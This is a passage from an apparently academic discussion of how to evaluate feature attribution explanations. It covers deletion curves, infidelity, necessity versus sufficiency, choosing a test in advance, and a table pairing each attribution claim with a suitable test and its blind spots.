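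Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the attributions over at least 25 models and reporting a tie when two features are equally important. This may be a good way to describe what models trained on these data tend to rely on. But a loan refusal notice has to describe the model that made the decision, even if another training run would have relied on something else. The averaged ranking would fit only if the lender used all the models together to make its decisions. Caraker and colleagues also measure importance over a whole dataset, so their figures don't directly show how often an individual applicant's reasons would change.

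### Choosing a test before seeing the scores

Iselborn and colleagues propose reporting prediction change for contributions alongside DPC for slopes. Scoring the two claims separately is clearly better than using a single ranking of all methods. But DPC does not reliably identify a correct gradient under either reading of its formula, so small-noise infidelity is a safer measure to report with prediction change, even though it takes more computation.

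Researchers should also say which claim they are testing before they compute any scores. Otherwise they can look through the metrics for one that favours their method and choose a claim to match. Sarpong and Commey list five assumptions that give an attribution its meaning:

- what it means for a feature to be absent,
- the reference input,
- the path from the reference to the input,
- the distribution of perturbations,
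- the rule for passing a score back through a network.

Not every method uses all five, but a paper that states the relevant ones makes it much easier to choose a suitable test.

A metric's name isn't enough to identify the claim. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) uses "sensitivity" for what other papers call comprehensiveness, while Bilodeau and colleagues use it for the rate at which a test detects a given behaviour.

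The full curves are useful because a single number can hide the fact that they cross. In the four-feature model, the attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) has an ABPC of 1.2, while the other two have 0.8 each. As features are removed, the model's score goes from 20 to 8, 6, 0 and 0 in the MoRF order, and from 20 to 19, 1, 0 and 0 in the LeRF order. The LeRF curve is 11 higher after one removal but 5 lower after two. The curves therefore show, as the ABPC alone does not, that the attribution identifies the most important single feature but the wrong pair.

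Reference explanations show whether a score is good or bad for a given model. They are most useful alongside a linear model's slopes and contributions. If either scores worse than random numbers, the metric is unsuitable for that type of claim, even if the other scores well.

Necessity and sufficiency need separate tests too. A set of features is necessary if the prediction would fail without it and sufficient if it can support the prediction by itself. Suppose two factors are both bad. If a penalty requires both, each is necessary but not sufficient. If either one triggers the penalty, each is sufficient but not necessary. *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (2024) combines the two properties into one probability, so a low value doesn't show which one is missing.

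The table matches each claim with a test that suits it and a known blind spot.

| Claim | Suitable test | Known blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Slope: how the score responds to small changes in each feature | Infidelity with noise as large as the changes that matter to the user | Larger changes; with very tiny noise, it checks little more than the derivative |
| Contribution: how much each feature added relative to a stated baseline | Removal of random sets of features, comparing the drops with the summed attributions; AOPC or ABPC if only the order matters | Features that lie at their baseline; interactions that one number per feature can't record |
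| Necessity: the prediction depends on these features | Comprehensiveness, with the number of features fixed in advance | Features that can stand in for each other; drops caused by the filler value |
| Sufficiency: these features are enough for the prediction | Sufficiency or insertion, with more than one filler | Rerouting through other parts of the network; inputs far from the training data |
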